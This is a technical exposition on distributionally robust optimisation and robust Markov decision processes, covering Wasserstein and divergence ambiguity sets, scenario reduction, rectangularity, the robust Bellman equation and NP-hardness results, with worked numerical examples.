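Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the calculation requires no search over all possible outcomes if φ grows faster than linearly. The reason is that nature can only reweight outcomes that already have positive nominal probability, which is also the main weakness of these sets. If the nominal distribution is a list of past sales, no distribution in the ball contains a sales figure the shop has not already seen.

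A reweighting set common in finance limits the factor by which any outcome's probability can be multiplied. If the limit is 5, the worst expected loss is the average loss over the worst fifth of cases, known as the *conditional value-at-risk*. For the accident, this is 0.5.

### Wasserstein balls

A *Wasserstein ball* limits how much probability nature can move and how far. Moving a share $q$ of the probability over a distance $d$ counts as $qd^p$, for a chosen power $p \ge 1$, and nature may rearrange the nominal distribution in any way that keeps the total at or below $\varepsilon^p$. Nature can therefore put probability on outcomes that are missing from the data, though the farther an outcome is from the data, the less probability nature can move there.

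The dual puts a price λ on transport. For data points $\hat z_i$ with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p + \sum_i w_i \sup_z\big[\ell(z) - \lambda\|z-\hat z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

Each data point moves to wherever the loss minus the transport penalty is highest. The formula gives an upper bound for every λ because, for any distribution in the set, the subtracted penalties total at most $\lambda\varepsilon^p$, which the first term adds back.

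Suppose a shop has seen demand of 6, 9 and 12, stocks 10 units, and loses 3 for each unit it is short. Its average loss on the data is 2. Let $p = 1$ and ε = 1. If λ is below 3, then once a point is above 10, moving it further up increases the loss by more than the penalty, so the supremum is infinite. At λ = 3, moving a point gives no net gain, so the bound is 3 × 1 + 2 = 5. Moving the observation of 12 up to 15 attains this bound. For convex losses whose slope never exceeds a limit but comes arbitrarily close to it far from the data, the worst case over the whole space is the nominal average plus ε times that limit. With a linear prediction rule, this extra term becomes a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

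*Tractable Reformulations of DRO Problems over Structured Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2025) gives conditions that make the inner search manageable, both for ordinary Wasserstein balls and for a more elaborate set. When $p = 1$, the loss can be the largest of finitely many concave functions of the outcome, provided the possible outcomes form a closed convex region. Each function then gives an easy concave maximisation. If the functions are linear and the region has flat faces, a suitable choice of distance gives a linear programme. When $p = 2$ and outcomes range over the whole space, the loss can be any quadratic function, and the dual is a *semidefinite programme*, a generalisation of linear programming that polynomial-time methods can solve to high accuracy.

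The loss must also grow no faster than the $p$-th power of the distance. With $p = 1$ and a squared loss, nature can move a share $q$ of the probability over a distance $\varepsilon/q$. The average distance moved is always $\varepsilon$, but the move adds about $\varepsilon^2/q$ to the expected loss, which grows without bound as $q$ shrinks.

The sizes of different sets are not comparable, as the accident example shows. Every row below uses 0.05 as the size.

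| Set | What nature may do | Highest accident probability |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | replace 5% of the nominal distribution | 0.145 |
| Total variation | shift 5 percentage points of probability to any outcome | 0.150 |
| Pearson χ², with φ(t) = (t − 1)² | reweight nominal outcomes | 0.167 |
| Kullback-Leibler | reweight nominal outcomes | 0.207 |
| Wasserstein, $p = 1$, accident at distance 1 from normal operation | move probability | 0.150 |
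| Wasserstein, $p = 1$, accident at distance 0.1 from normal operation | move probability | 0.600 |

Only the Wasserstein ball accounts for how close normal operation comes to an accident. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether the distance between outcomes is meaningful. The later discussion of the set's size covers how to choose the radius from data.

### Large sets can be easy

With the largest possible ambiguity set, which contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome of each action matters, so

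$$\min_x\max_{P} E_P[\ell(x,Z)] = \min_x\max_z \ell(x,z).$$

The right-hand side is ordinary *robust optimisation*, which involves no probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it can be easier than planning with a single known distribution. When $Z$ has many components, computing an expected loss means evaluating a high-dimensional integral, which is provably hard even for some very simple losses and distributions.

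Sets of intermediate size can also be easy to handle. Aigner, Denzler and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider a finite list of scenarios with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each. For a fixed decision, the agent finds the worst distribution by giving every scenario its lower limit, then raising the probabilities of the worst scenarios up to their upper limits until the total reaches one. To optimise the decision as well, the agent uses the dual, which adds two variables and one constraint per scenario, so the problem grows only in proportion to the number of scenarios.

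In one case, enlarging the set turns a hard problem into an easy one. If a quadratic loss curves upwards in every direction, finding the worst outcome in a cube with many dimensions is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball with $p = 2$ that is restricted to the cube is just as hard if the radius is large enough to include every distribution on the cube. If outcomes may also lie outside the cube, the set is larger, but the semidefinite programme described above finds its worst case. The result is a safe but possibly loose bound on the worst case over the smaller set.

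### Where the calculation becomes hard

The cube example shows the usual reason a worst case is hard to compute. The dual has few variables, but its constraint must hold at every possible outcome. Checking this means finding the outcome that comes closest to violating the constraint, and if that search is hard, computing the worst case is hard too.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, moment constraints that go beyond means and variances to third and higher moments generally make the worst case NP-hard to compute, because the agent must check whether a high-degree polynomial in several variables is ever negative. Increasingly large semidefinite programmes give progressively better bounds on the worst case.

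Even a linear loss can cause difficulty if the agent cares about more than its average. The quantity $\lambda\log E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ from the Kullback-Leibler dual, called *entropic risk*, weights large losses heavily. It is easy to compute for one known distribution on a finite list of outcomes. If the agent knows only the mean of $Z$ and some linear inequalities that $Z$ satisfies, the expected value of a linear loss is the same under every distribution in the set, but the worst-case entropic risk is NP-hard to compute. The dual requires a plane that lies above the exponential of the loss throughout the region defined by the inequalities, and checking this means maximising the exponential minus the plane. When the losses are small relative to $\lambda$, this difference is almost a quadratic, and maximising a quadratic over a region with flat faces is NP-hard even if it curves upwards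 in only one direction.

A Markov set and a Kullback-Leibler ball are each easy to handle alone, but combining the two descriptions can make a problem intractable. This happens in the entropic risk problem, where an agent knows only the mean of the nominal distribution and nature may choose a different distribution, subject to a penalty of λ times its divergence from the nominal one.

Extra information can also increase the size of the calculation. Chaouach and colleagues study uncertainty with several independent components, such as wind power and electricity demand. They set a separate transport budget for each component, so the whole budget cannot go to one of them. Because the components are independent, any observed value of one could occur with any observed value of another, and the nominal distribution includes all the combinations. The set can then be smaller and still contain the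 true distribution with the same confidence. But 100 samples of five components give 10¹⁰ combinations, and each adds variables and constraints to the dual.

### Using fewer scenarios

Chaouach and colleagues reduce the number of combinations by clustering. They replace the observed values of each component with a few representative ones, then enlarge each transport budget by the distance between the original and the clustered data. By the triangle inequality, the new set contains every distribution in the old one.

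In a simulation, a buyer had 20 samples each of renewable output and demand, and wanted to buy just enough extra power to cover demand at least 80% of the time. Clustering cut the 400 combinations to 72. To meet a conditional value-at-risk version of this requirement in 90% of trials, the unclustered set had to be large enough to need an enclosing ball of radius 0.4612, and the clustered set one of radius 0.4637. An ordinary Wasserstein ball needed a radius of 0.6 and led the buyer to purchase considerably more power. Clustering therefore lost almost nothing here, but this problem, with two components and 400 combinations, was small enough to solve without it.

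Aigner and colleagues give a method that works with any ambiguity set, but only for certain losses. All uncertain quantities must be positive, and the loss must increase with them and scale in proportion to them, as the total cost of a route does with the costs of its links. The method sorts the scenarios into groups, picks a representative for each group, and gives it the group's combined probability. If no scenario exceeds its representative by more than a factor α in any component, and no representative exceeds a scenario in its group by more than a factor β, then the loss from any decision changes by at most these factors. The best decision for the reduced problem therefore has a worst-case loss of at most αβ times the true optimum. For example, if every cost in a group lies between 8 and 12 and the representative is 10, then α = 1.2 and β = 1.25, so the worst-case loss is at most 1.5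 times the optimum.

They tested this on 17 problems from MIPLIB, a public library of optimisation problems with whole-number variables, reducing up to 50 scenarios to between one and five. Solution time fell by a factor of up to 100, while the worst-case loss stayed below 1.35 times the optimum. On the problem with the largest errors, replacing 45 scenarios with one raised the worst-case loss by about 22%.

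The results were much weaker for portfolios, where there were at most ten scenarios, each a yearly covariance matrix, and the loss was the variance of the return. The worst-case variance was mostly between 2 and 2.5 times the optimum, a large increase for shortening a list that was already short. The reported savings also exclude the time spent on clustering. In the portfolio tests, finding the optimal groups took a median of 8.4 seconds and nearly 48 minutes in the slowest case. A standard heuristic, k-means, never took more than 3 milliseconds and often gave groups that were about as good, but it has no comparable guarantee and did worse when the loss was strongly nonlinear in the scenarios.

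### Combining several sources

An agent with several sources of evidence can build one ambiguity set from each and keep only the distributions that belong to all of them. This makes the set smaller and the worst case less pessimistic, but the calculation becomes much harder. With Wasserstein balls around several samples, the known exact methods involve every combination of one data point from each sample, so three samples of 100 points give a million combinations. Şen and colleagues cite a proof that, for balls with $p = 2$, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any distribution lies in all of them, if both the number of balls and the number of dimensions can grow.

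Their remedy is a dual that handles each set separately. Split the loss into functions $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$, one for each set $\mathcal{B}_k$, whose sum is nowhere below the loss. For any distribution $P$ in all the sets,

$$E_P[\ell] \le \sum_k E_P[\lambda_k] \le \sum_k \max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_k} E_Q[\lambda_k].$$

Under suitable conditions, the best possible split makes this bound exact, but finding it requires searching over all continuous functions. Şen and colleagues consider only splits in which each $\lambda_k$ is a fixed share of the loss plus a correction, with the corrections summing to zero. The corrections are linear functions of the outcome in their "static" version and can also be quadratic in their "affine" version.

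Suppose the loss is $z$, and one source limits its mean to 1 and another to 3. If each source is given half the loss, the bound is the average of the two worst cases, which is 2. The corrections can add $z/2$ to the first half and subtract it from the second, so that the whole loss goes to the more informative source. The bound then falls to 1, which is exact.

For suitable losses, the size of the static problem grows with the sum of the sample sizes, so the three samples of 100 contribute 300 points instead of a million combinations. The affine version does not have this advantage in general, because its quadratic corrections can make the inner search hard again. However, it is exact for quadratic losses with $p = 2$ Wasserstein balls around Gaussian distributions. Both versions can give a finite bound even when the sets have no distribution in common, so a reasonable-looking bound is not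 evidence that the sources are compatible.

Şen and colleagues first tested the bounds on an investor who divides capital between ten assets. Where they could compute the exact value, the affine bound was within 14% of it as they varied the number of sources, and within 23% as they varied the sample size. Methods that average the sources or merge them into one ball overshot the exact value by 33–51% when the number of sources varied and by up to 101% when the sample size varied. With 20 sources, the affine bound was 28% below the static one.

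A method with a tighter bound can still make worse decisions. In a second experiment, a coffee shop had five weeks of accurate sales data for one product and longer records for four others, in which some entries were four times too high. Each of the five products took a turn as the one with scarce data, and the affine method earned the most every time, at 31 to 40 a day. The next two methods, one averaging the worst cases over the separate sets and the other using one ball around a weighted mixture of the samples, earned 27 to 37. The static method earned less than either, at 4 to 20, and pooling all the records lost money on every product. The theoretical ranking of the bounds holds only for sets of the same size, but here each method's size was tuned separately on the five accurate weeks. Şen and colleagues suggest that the errors distorted variances much more than means, and only the affine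 method compares variances across sources. The affine method took about 19 seconds, while the static method and the two that average or mix took a fraction of a second. A simplified affine version with fewer quadratic terms came within about 5% of the full version's results in under half a second.

The separate duals also make it possible to train a neural network on such a combination. In a test on credit-card defaults, the method had no individual records, only noisy averages for the numerical data and a noisy histogram for the categories. When the hidden data set had 6,000 records, the affine method's prediction loss was 18% above that of a network trained on the records themselves. The gap was 32% with only the averages and 35% with only the histogram. Because the loss is not concave in the data, training could only approximate the worst cases, and the network has no strict guarantee.

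## Planning over many steps when uncertainty is separate for each state

In a robust Markov decision process, changing the transition probabilities in one state alters how often the process visits the others, so finding the worst-case probabilities is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes manageable if each state's transition probabilities can vary independently, because the search then splits into one small problem per state.

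### Rectangular sets

The agent's policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, while nature must pick one kernel from the ambiguity set at the start and keep it.

Let $P_s$ be the transition probabilities out of state $s$ under all actions, and $P_{sa}$ those under action $a$ alone. The set is *s-rectangular* if it consists of all the kernels formed by choosing each $P_s$ independently from its own set $\mathcal{P}_s$. It is *sa-rectangular* if each $P_{sa}$ can also be chosen independently from its own set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, so every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular. Under Grand-Clément's test, a set is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every kernel that copies one of its members in some states and another member in the rest.

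The factory machine from the earlier example breaks with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 when the owner runs it hard. Everything else about it is certain, so the set is sa-rectangular. If the machine also has a medium speed that always breaks it half as often as the high speed, the two breakdown rates move together and the set is no longer sa-rectangular. It is still s-rectangular, because both rates belong to the working state. Finally, suppose that poor spare parts make both breakdowns and failed repairs more frequent. One unknown quantity then governs both the working and the broken state. A kernel with rare breakdowns and frequent failed repairs fails the copying test, so this set is not rectangular in either sense.

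In practice the agent usually estimates a nominal kernel from data and allows deviations from it. A separate limit on the deviation of each $P_{sa}$ gives an sa-rectangular set. A budget that all the actions in a state share gives an s-rectangular one, while a single budget for the whole kernel gives neither. (Economists also call some sets of priors rectangular, for a related reason that concerns updating.)

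### Nature's own planning problem

Suppose the agent has fixed a stationary policy π, and nature chooses the transition kernel to minimize the agent's return. Nature then faces an MDP with the same states. Its action in state $s$ is a choice of $P_s$ from $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward. A stationary deterministic policy for nature picks one $P_s$ for each state. If $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular, any such collection of picks is a kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, so nature's stationary deterministic policies are exactly the kernels it may choose.

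The theory of ordinary MDPs now applies to nature. If the set is also *compact* (closed and bounded), the worst-case values of π are the only solution of

$$v^\pi(s) = \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v^\pi(s')\big],$$

and a single kernel is worst from every starting state. For the owner who always runs the machine hard, with γ = 0.5, a working machine is worth more than a broken one, so nature picks the breakdown probability of 0.8. The equations become $v(\text{working}) = 7 + 0.5\,[0.2\,v(\text{working}) + 0.8\,v(\text{broken})]$ and $v(\text{broken}) = -5 + 0.5\,v(\text{working})$. They give about 7.14 and −1.43.

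Uncertainty about rewards alone is easier to handle. For a given policy and kernel, the return is linear in the rewards: it is a weighted sum, with each weight equal to the expected discounted number of times the agent collects that reward. If there are finitely many possible reward functions, a linear programme can therefore find the policy with the best worst-case return without assuming rectangularity. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because they multiply along a path.

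### The robust Bellman equation

To find the best policy, the agent also maximises in each state:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s)}\; \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is a probability distribution over the actions in state $s$. Under sa-rectangularity, nature can minimise each term of the sum over actions separately, so the agent only has to compute each action's worst-case value and choose the action with the highest.

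Value iteration works on this equation as it does on the ordinary one. For the machine it gives the following values.

| Round | Run hard, worst case | Run gently | Value of working | Value of broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 | −5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 7.15 | 7.75 | 7.75 | −1.25 |
| Limit | 7.4 | 8 | 8 | −1 |

In round 1 the future value is still zero, so running hard looks best. In round 2 a working machine is worth 7 and a broken one −5. Running hard is then worth 7 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 5) = 5.7 in the worst case and running gently is worth 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5, so the owner switches to running gently and does so in every later round. With the limiting values, running gently is worth 8 and running hard at breakdown probability $p$ is worth $11 - 4.5p$, so the owner prefers to run gently only because the interval includes probabilities above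 two thirds.

As in an ordinary MDP, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after $t$ rounds it is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error. In the table it falls from 8 to 4, 0.5 and 0.25. The agent can stop once a round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), because every value is then within ε of the truth. If the first round changes the values by at most 1, reaching an error of at most 0.01 takes at most 70 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 922 for γ = 0.99. A policy based on values with error ε can fall short of the best guarantee by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 0.18 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

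Grand-Clément's notes prove that if the set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, the solution of the equation is the best guarantee that any policy can achieve, and some stationary policy achieves it from every starting state. The minimax theorem applies within each state, because the expression is linear in $\pi(s)$ and in $P_s$ once the values $v(s')$ on the right-hand side are held constant. It does not apply directly to the whole problem, because the return is generally not concave in the policy or convex in the kernel. But rectangularity allows nature to combine its choices for the separate states into one kernel $P^*$, and the agent's choices form a policy $\pi^*$, so that each is a best reply to the other. Against $P^*$ the agent faces an ordinary MDP in which $\pi^*$ is optimal, so no policy can guarantee more, even if it uses memory.

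### The cost of each round

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a round of ordinary value iteration takes about $S^2A$ multiplications. A robust round must also find the worst probabilities, and how much computation that takes depends on the set of allowed probabilities.

For sa-rectangular sets, finding the worst case for each state and action means minimising a linear function of one distribution. This is the same as the one-stage problem, so the earlier methods for probability limits and Kullback-Leibler balls apply here too.

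Sets that are only s-rectangular are harder to handle because the actions in a state share one budget for nature's changes. Suppose a state has two actions, each leading either to success, worth 10, or to failure, worth 0. The nominal success probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, and nature can subtract 0.3 in total. If the agent always picks the better action, nature subtracts all 0.3 from it and the agent expects 5. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose, it expects 7.5 under the nominal probabilities. Each 0.1 that nature subtracts from either action lowers this by only 0.5, so the agent is guaranteed an expected payoff of 6. An sa-rectangular set that let nature subtract 0.3 from each action would reduce the best guarantee to 5.

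Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, give a fast method for sets with such a shared budget. By the minimax theorem, nature can move first without changing the value, and it then tries to minimize the value of the best action. For a given target value, the algorithm computes, separately for each action, the smallest deviation from the nominal distribution that lowers the action's value to the target. Nature can reach the target if these deviations together fit within the budget. In the example, a target of 6 requires a deviation of 0.2 for one action and 0.1 for the other, which uses up the budget exactly. A target of 5 would require 0.5 in total, which exceeds the budget. The algorithm only has to search for the lowest target that nature can reach within the budget.

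The calculation for a single action is a *projection problem*, which means finding the nearest distribution that satisfies a constraint. Ho and colleagues give an exact solution when the deviation is a weighted sum of absolute or squared differences, and an approximate one for two divergences. Their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary value iteration. An earlier method by Derman and colleagues was nearly as fast as solving an ordinary MDP, but its worst-case "probabilities" could be negative or fail to add up to 1, which can make the policies too cautious.

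Value iteration slows down as γ approaches 1, even when each round takes little computation. Linear programming avoids this problem for ordinary MDPs. Grand-Clément derives a linear programme for sa-rectangular sets in which each $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ has finitely many corners, but it is impractical because its size grows with the number of deterministic policies. In 2024, Grand-Clément and Petrik found a convex formulation for s-rectangular sets, but its coefficients are exponentially large. Ho and colleagues do not consider this formulation efficient yet, although they think it could lead to a proof that robust MDPs are solvable in polynomial time.

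### Turn-based and simultaneous games

The two kinds of rectangularity correspond to two kinds of *stochastic game*, a model Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, two players repeatedly choose moves that determine the payoff and the next state.

An sa-rectangular robust MDP is a turn-based game. In state $s$ the agent chooses an action $a$, and play moves to an intermediate position $(s,a)$, where nature chooses the distribution of the next state. One step of the MDP takes two turns, so the discount factor per turn is $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Nature responds to the action the agent has taken, so the agent gains nothing by randomising, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Nature can also move first without doing worse, because it can choose a worst response to every action in advance. This is why the results for sa-rectangular sets do not require convexity.

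An s-rectangular robust MDP is like a game with simultaneous moves, because nature chooses the distributions for all the actions in a state without knowing which action the agent will draw. As in rock-paper-scissors, it can be that every optimal policy is randomised. The agent never needs to randomise over more actions than one plus the dimension of $\mathcal{P}_s$.

The optimal probabilities can be irrational even when all the inputs are rational. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent with γ = 0.5 tries one of two keys at each step until a door opens. Key 1 works with probability $p$ and key 2 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Opening the door is worth 1 with key 1 and 2 with key 2. The best policy tries key 1 with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, and guarantees a value of about 0.85. An ordinary MDP never requires irrational probabilities, because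 some optimal policy is always deterministic.

Ho and colleagues note that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies than sa-rectangular ones, for example when the agent estimates the set from data. The advantage comes from restricting nature's choices, so it is real only if the errors in the estimates for different actions are in fact subject to a shared limit.

### Choosing once or choosing again

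In a stochastic game, nature can change its move every time the process returns to a state, whereas in a robust MDP it chooses a kernel once. This difference can matter a great deal for some uncertainty sets, but it doesn't matter for compact convex rectangular sets, because there nature has a best strategy that makes the same move on every visit to a state.

Grand-Clément shows this with a fuller version of the two-lever machine. The agent pulls a lever, moves to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, and then returns to the start. The left lever leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the right lever with probability $1-p$. Nature must choose either $p=0$ or $p=1$, and it chooses only once. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

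A stationary policy that pulls the left lever with probability $x$ reaches the good state with probability $x$ if $p=1$ and $1-x$ if $p=0$. The best choice is $x = 0.5$. Rewards arrive at every second step, so this guarantees

$$\tfrac12(\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots) = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma^2)} \approx 2.37.$$

A policy with memory can toss a coin the first time, see where the lever leads, and pull the right one ever after. Only the first reward is then uncertain, and the guarantee is

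$$\tfrac12\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots \approx 4.29.$$

No policy can guarantee more than this. If a fair coin toss at the start set $p$ to either 0 or 1, the agent's first pull would succeed half the time under any policy.

If nature can instead choose any $p$ between 0 and 1, it can choose 0.5. There is then nothing to learn, and every policy earns 2.37. Adding the mixtures of the two kernels therefore cuts the best guarantee by 45%. Only one state has uncertain transitions, so the set is s-rectangular with or without the mixtures, and the loss is due to the mixtures alone.

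As in one-stage problems, adding mixtures of the priors changes neither the guarantee nor the choice. A prior that gives half its weight to $p=0$ and half to $p=1$ still allows the agent to earn 4.29, because the first result reveals all the later ones. Under the kernel with $p=0.5$, by contrast, the results are independent of each other. An agent that replaces a list of kernels with their averages therefore loses the benefit of learning.

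Value iteration gives no warning of this. With the two-kernel set it returns 2.37 and a fair coin toss, which is the best stationary policy. The best guarantee for the lever machine depends on what nature may do:

| Nature chooses | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| $p=0$ or $p=1$, once | 4.29 |
| any $p$ from 0 to 1, once | 2.37 |
| $p=0$ or $p=1$ again before each pull | 2.37 |
| $p=0$ or $p=1$ again after seeing which lever the agent pulls | 0 |

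Grand-Clément shows that if nature chooses a model at every step after seeing the current state, the problem has the same optimal stationary policies as one with the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original set. If nature also sees the action, the same holds for the smallest sa-rectangular set. Constraints that link states matter only if nature must choose before seeing the current state. A rectangular set therefore naturally describes an environment that keeps changing, but it may be far too pessimistic for one that is fixed but unknown.

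The same distinction matters when the kernel is itself random. In a *distributionally robust MDP*, the kernel is drawn from an unknown probability distribution, and the agent knows only a set of possible distributions, such as a Wasserstein ball. If a new kernel is drawn at each step, independently of the past, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ is the average of $P(s,a,s')$ over the draws. The agent can therefore replace each distribution by its average kernel and solve an ordinary robust MDP over the set of averages. For the lever machine, drawing $p=0$ or $p=1$ with equal chances before every pull is the same as having $p=0.5$. The reduction fails if a single draw holds for the whole process, because the agent can then learn which kernel it faces.

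### Why the set has to be rectangular

Without rectangularity, the Bellman equation can understate the worst-case return. For example, a system moves between rooms A and B, with no actions to choose, and earns 1 each time it stays in the same room. From either room, it goes to A with the same unknown probability $q$. The Bellman equation takes the worst case in each room separately, which is $q=0$ in A and $q=1$ in B, so the system never stays put and the computed value is 0. But $q$ is the same in both rooms. With γ = 0.9 and a start in room A, the true worst case is about $q=0.47$, and the return is about 4.99.

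Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this problem affects every set that is not rectangular. They show that only rectangular sets allow *dynamic programming*, which means solving a problem through equations of the Bellman type, for every choice of rewards when the agent evaluates a fixed policy. Grand-Clément's notes extend this to the search for the best policy. The solution of the robust Bellman equation equals the best guarantee over the set's *convex hull* (the set together with all mixtures of its members), for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors, if and only if the hull is s-rectangular. The theorem concerns the hull because some members of a set never affect a linear minimisation. For example, adding the centre of a square to its four corners destroys the product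 structure but never lowers the minimum of a linear function.

The proof needs only the case γ = 0, where rewards after the first don't count. Suppose every state is equally likely to be the starting state. The Bellman equation uses the worst probabilities for each state separately, but the actual worst case must use one kernel for all states. The two calculations agree for every choice of rewards only if, for each choice, a single kernel is worst in every state. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this condition *simultaneous solvability*.

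It remains to show that simultaneous solvability makes the hull a product. If the hull were not a product, some combination of permitted choices for the individual states would form a kernel $P'$ outside it. Because the hull is closed and convex, a plane separates it from $P'$, so some linear function of the kernel is lower at $P'$ than anywhere in the hull. With the coefficients of that function as rewards, minimising state by state gives a lower total than any single kernel in the hull, which contradicts simultaneous solvability.

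Without rectangularity, the best action in one state can also depend on how likely the agent was to start in another. In another example adapted from Grand-Clément, an unknown $p$ between 0 and 1 affects two states, and again only the first reward counts. In state 1, the agent's best action gives an average reward of $1-p$. In state 2, it can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and get $2p-1$ on average. An agent that knows it will start in state 2 should decline, since $p$ might be 0. But if both states are equally likely, it should plan to accept the bet half the time in state 2. Its expected reward is then 0.25 for every $p$, because the bet's average reward rises as the reward in state 1 falls, whereas always declining would guarantee only 0.

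So no single policy is best for every starting distribution in this example. Grand-Clément shows that for compact convex sets, with at least two states and two actions, a policy that is best for every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the hull of the set has to be sa-rectangular, and the result no longer assumes that the set is convex.

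These theorems require the method to work for all rewards, including those that depend on the next state. If the rewards depend only on the current state and action, dynamic programming also works for some sets that are not rectangular. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that each of these sets gives every policy the same worst-case value as some rectangular set does. The theorems do not rule out solving other problems in different ways, such as by approximation or with algorithms for sets with a special form.

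## Why unstructured sets make planning intractable

Dynamic programming needs a rectangular set, and complexity theory limits what any method can do with sets of other shapes. The limits differ between three tasks: computing the worst-case return of a given policy, finding the policy with the highest worst-case return, and finding a policy whose worst-case return is close to the highest. In all three, nature picks one kernel at the start and keeps it.

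### Evaluating a fixed policy

Grand-Clément and colleagues consider fast policy evaluation an important property of an ambiguity set, partly because gradient methods for improving a policy need it as a subroutine. For unstructured sets, evaluation can be NP-hard even when the agent has no choices to make. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting a proof from Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from the round-trip problem described earlier, usually called the *Hamiltonian cycle* problem, for a network of $n$ vertices joined by one-way links.

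The reduction turns the vertices into states. The process starts at a vertex $s_0$ and earns 1 whenever it is there, including at the start, and nothing elsewhere. Nature may choose any transition matrix that uses only the links of the network and is *doubly stochastic*, meaning the probabilities entering each vertex sum to one, as do those leaving it. These matrices form a convex set described by a short list of linear constraints. But the condition on the entering probabilities jointly constrains the transitions from different states, so the set is generally not rectangular.

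Nature wants to keep the process away from $s_0$. Let τ be the number of steps until the process returns there. Each return restarts the process, so the return is

$$R = \frac{1}{1-E[\gamma^{\tau}]}.$$

In a doubly stochastic matrix, the process visits all the vertices it can reach from $s_0$ equally often in the long run. The average of τ is therefore the number of those vertices, which is at most $n$. Nature cannot push the average any higher, but it can make the returns more regular. Because $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of τ, irregular return times raise its average, and Jensen's inequality gives

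$$E[\gamma^\tau] \ge \gamma^{E[\tau]} \ge \gamma^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

The two sides are equal only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps.

If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, nature can follow it with certainty and reach this bound. For the converse, suppose that some matrix in the set reaches the bound. By Birkhoff's theorem, it is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which sends every vertex to one definite successor, splitting the network into loops. If the loop through $s_0$ in any of these matrices had fewer than $n$ vertices, the process would follow it with positive probability and come back to $s_0$ too early to reach the bound. So the loop contains all $n$ vertices and is a Hamiltonian cycle. The worst-case return therefore equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when a Hamiltonian cycle exists, so any fast way to compute it would also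 solve the round-trip problem quickly.

A network with three vertices shows how close the two cases can be. Links run both ways between A and B and between A and C, and B and C each have a link to themselves. There is no round trip, because no link joins B and C. Starting from A, nature's best choice is to send the process to B or C with equal probability, then at each step keep it there or send it back to A with equal probability. The time to get back to A averages 3 steps but varies, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted return is 3.79, compared with 3.69 for a round trip.

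Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that evaluating a policy's worst-case return is hard. As restated in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), their theorem is that this problem is strongly NP-hard for sets defined by linear inequalities, so it stays hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst-case return for such sets to within ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε). Value iteration can do so for rectangular sets when the discount factor is fixed.

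### Finding the best policy

When the set is a short list of kernels, one can easily evaluate a policy by solving a system of linear equations for its return under each kernel and taking the lowest. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that finding the best policy can still be NP-hard with only two kernels. The proof reduces from the *set partition* problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Li uses costs instead of returns, so the agent minimises and nature maximises.

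In the simpler version of the proof, the agent goes through one stage for each number $w$ and chooses left or right. Under kernel 1, going left incurs a loss of $w$ and going right incurs none, and under kernel 2 the losses are swapped. A deterministic policy therefore sorts the numbers into a left group and a right group, and its worst-case loss is the larger of the two sums. With the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the agent can go left for the 3 and right for the others, for a worst-case loss of 3. The worst-case loss can be as low as half the total only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

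An agent could defeat this construction by tossing a fair coin at every stage, because its average penalty would then be half the total under both kernels, whatever the numbers are. Li therefore adds a second choice that penalises randomising. At each stage the agent chooses at a point A, and one of the two directions leads to a point B, where it incurs a penalty of $w$ and chooses again.

| Choice at A | Choice at B | Cost under kernel 1 | Cost under kernel 2 |
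|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | $w$ | 0 |
| right | left | 0 | $w$ |
| left | left | $w+1$ | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | $w+1$ |

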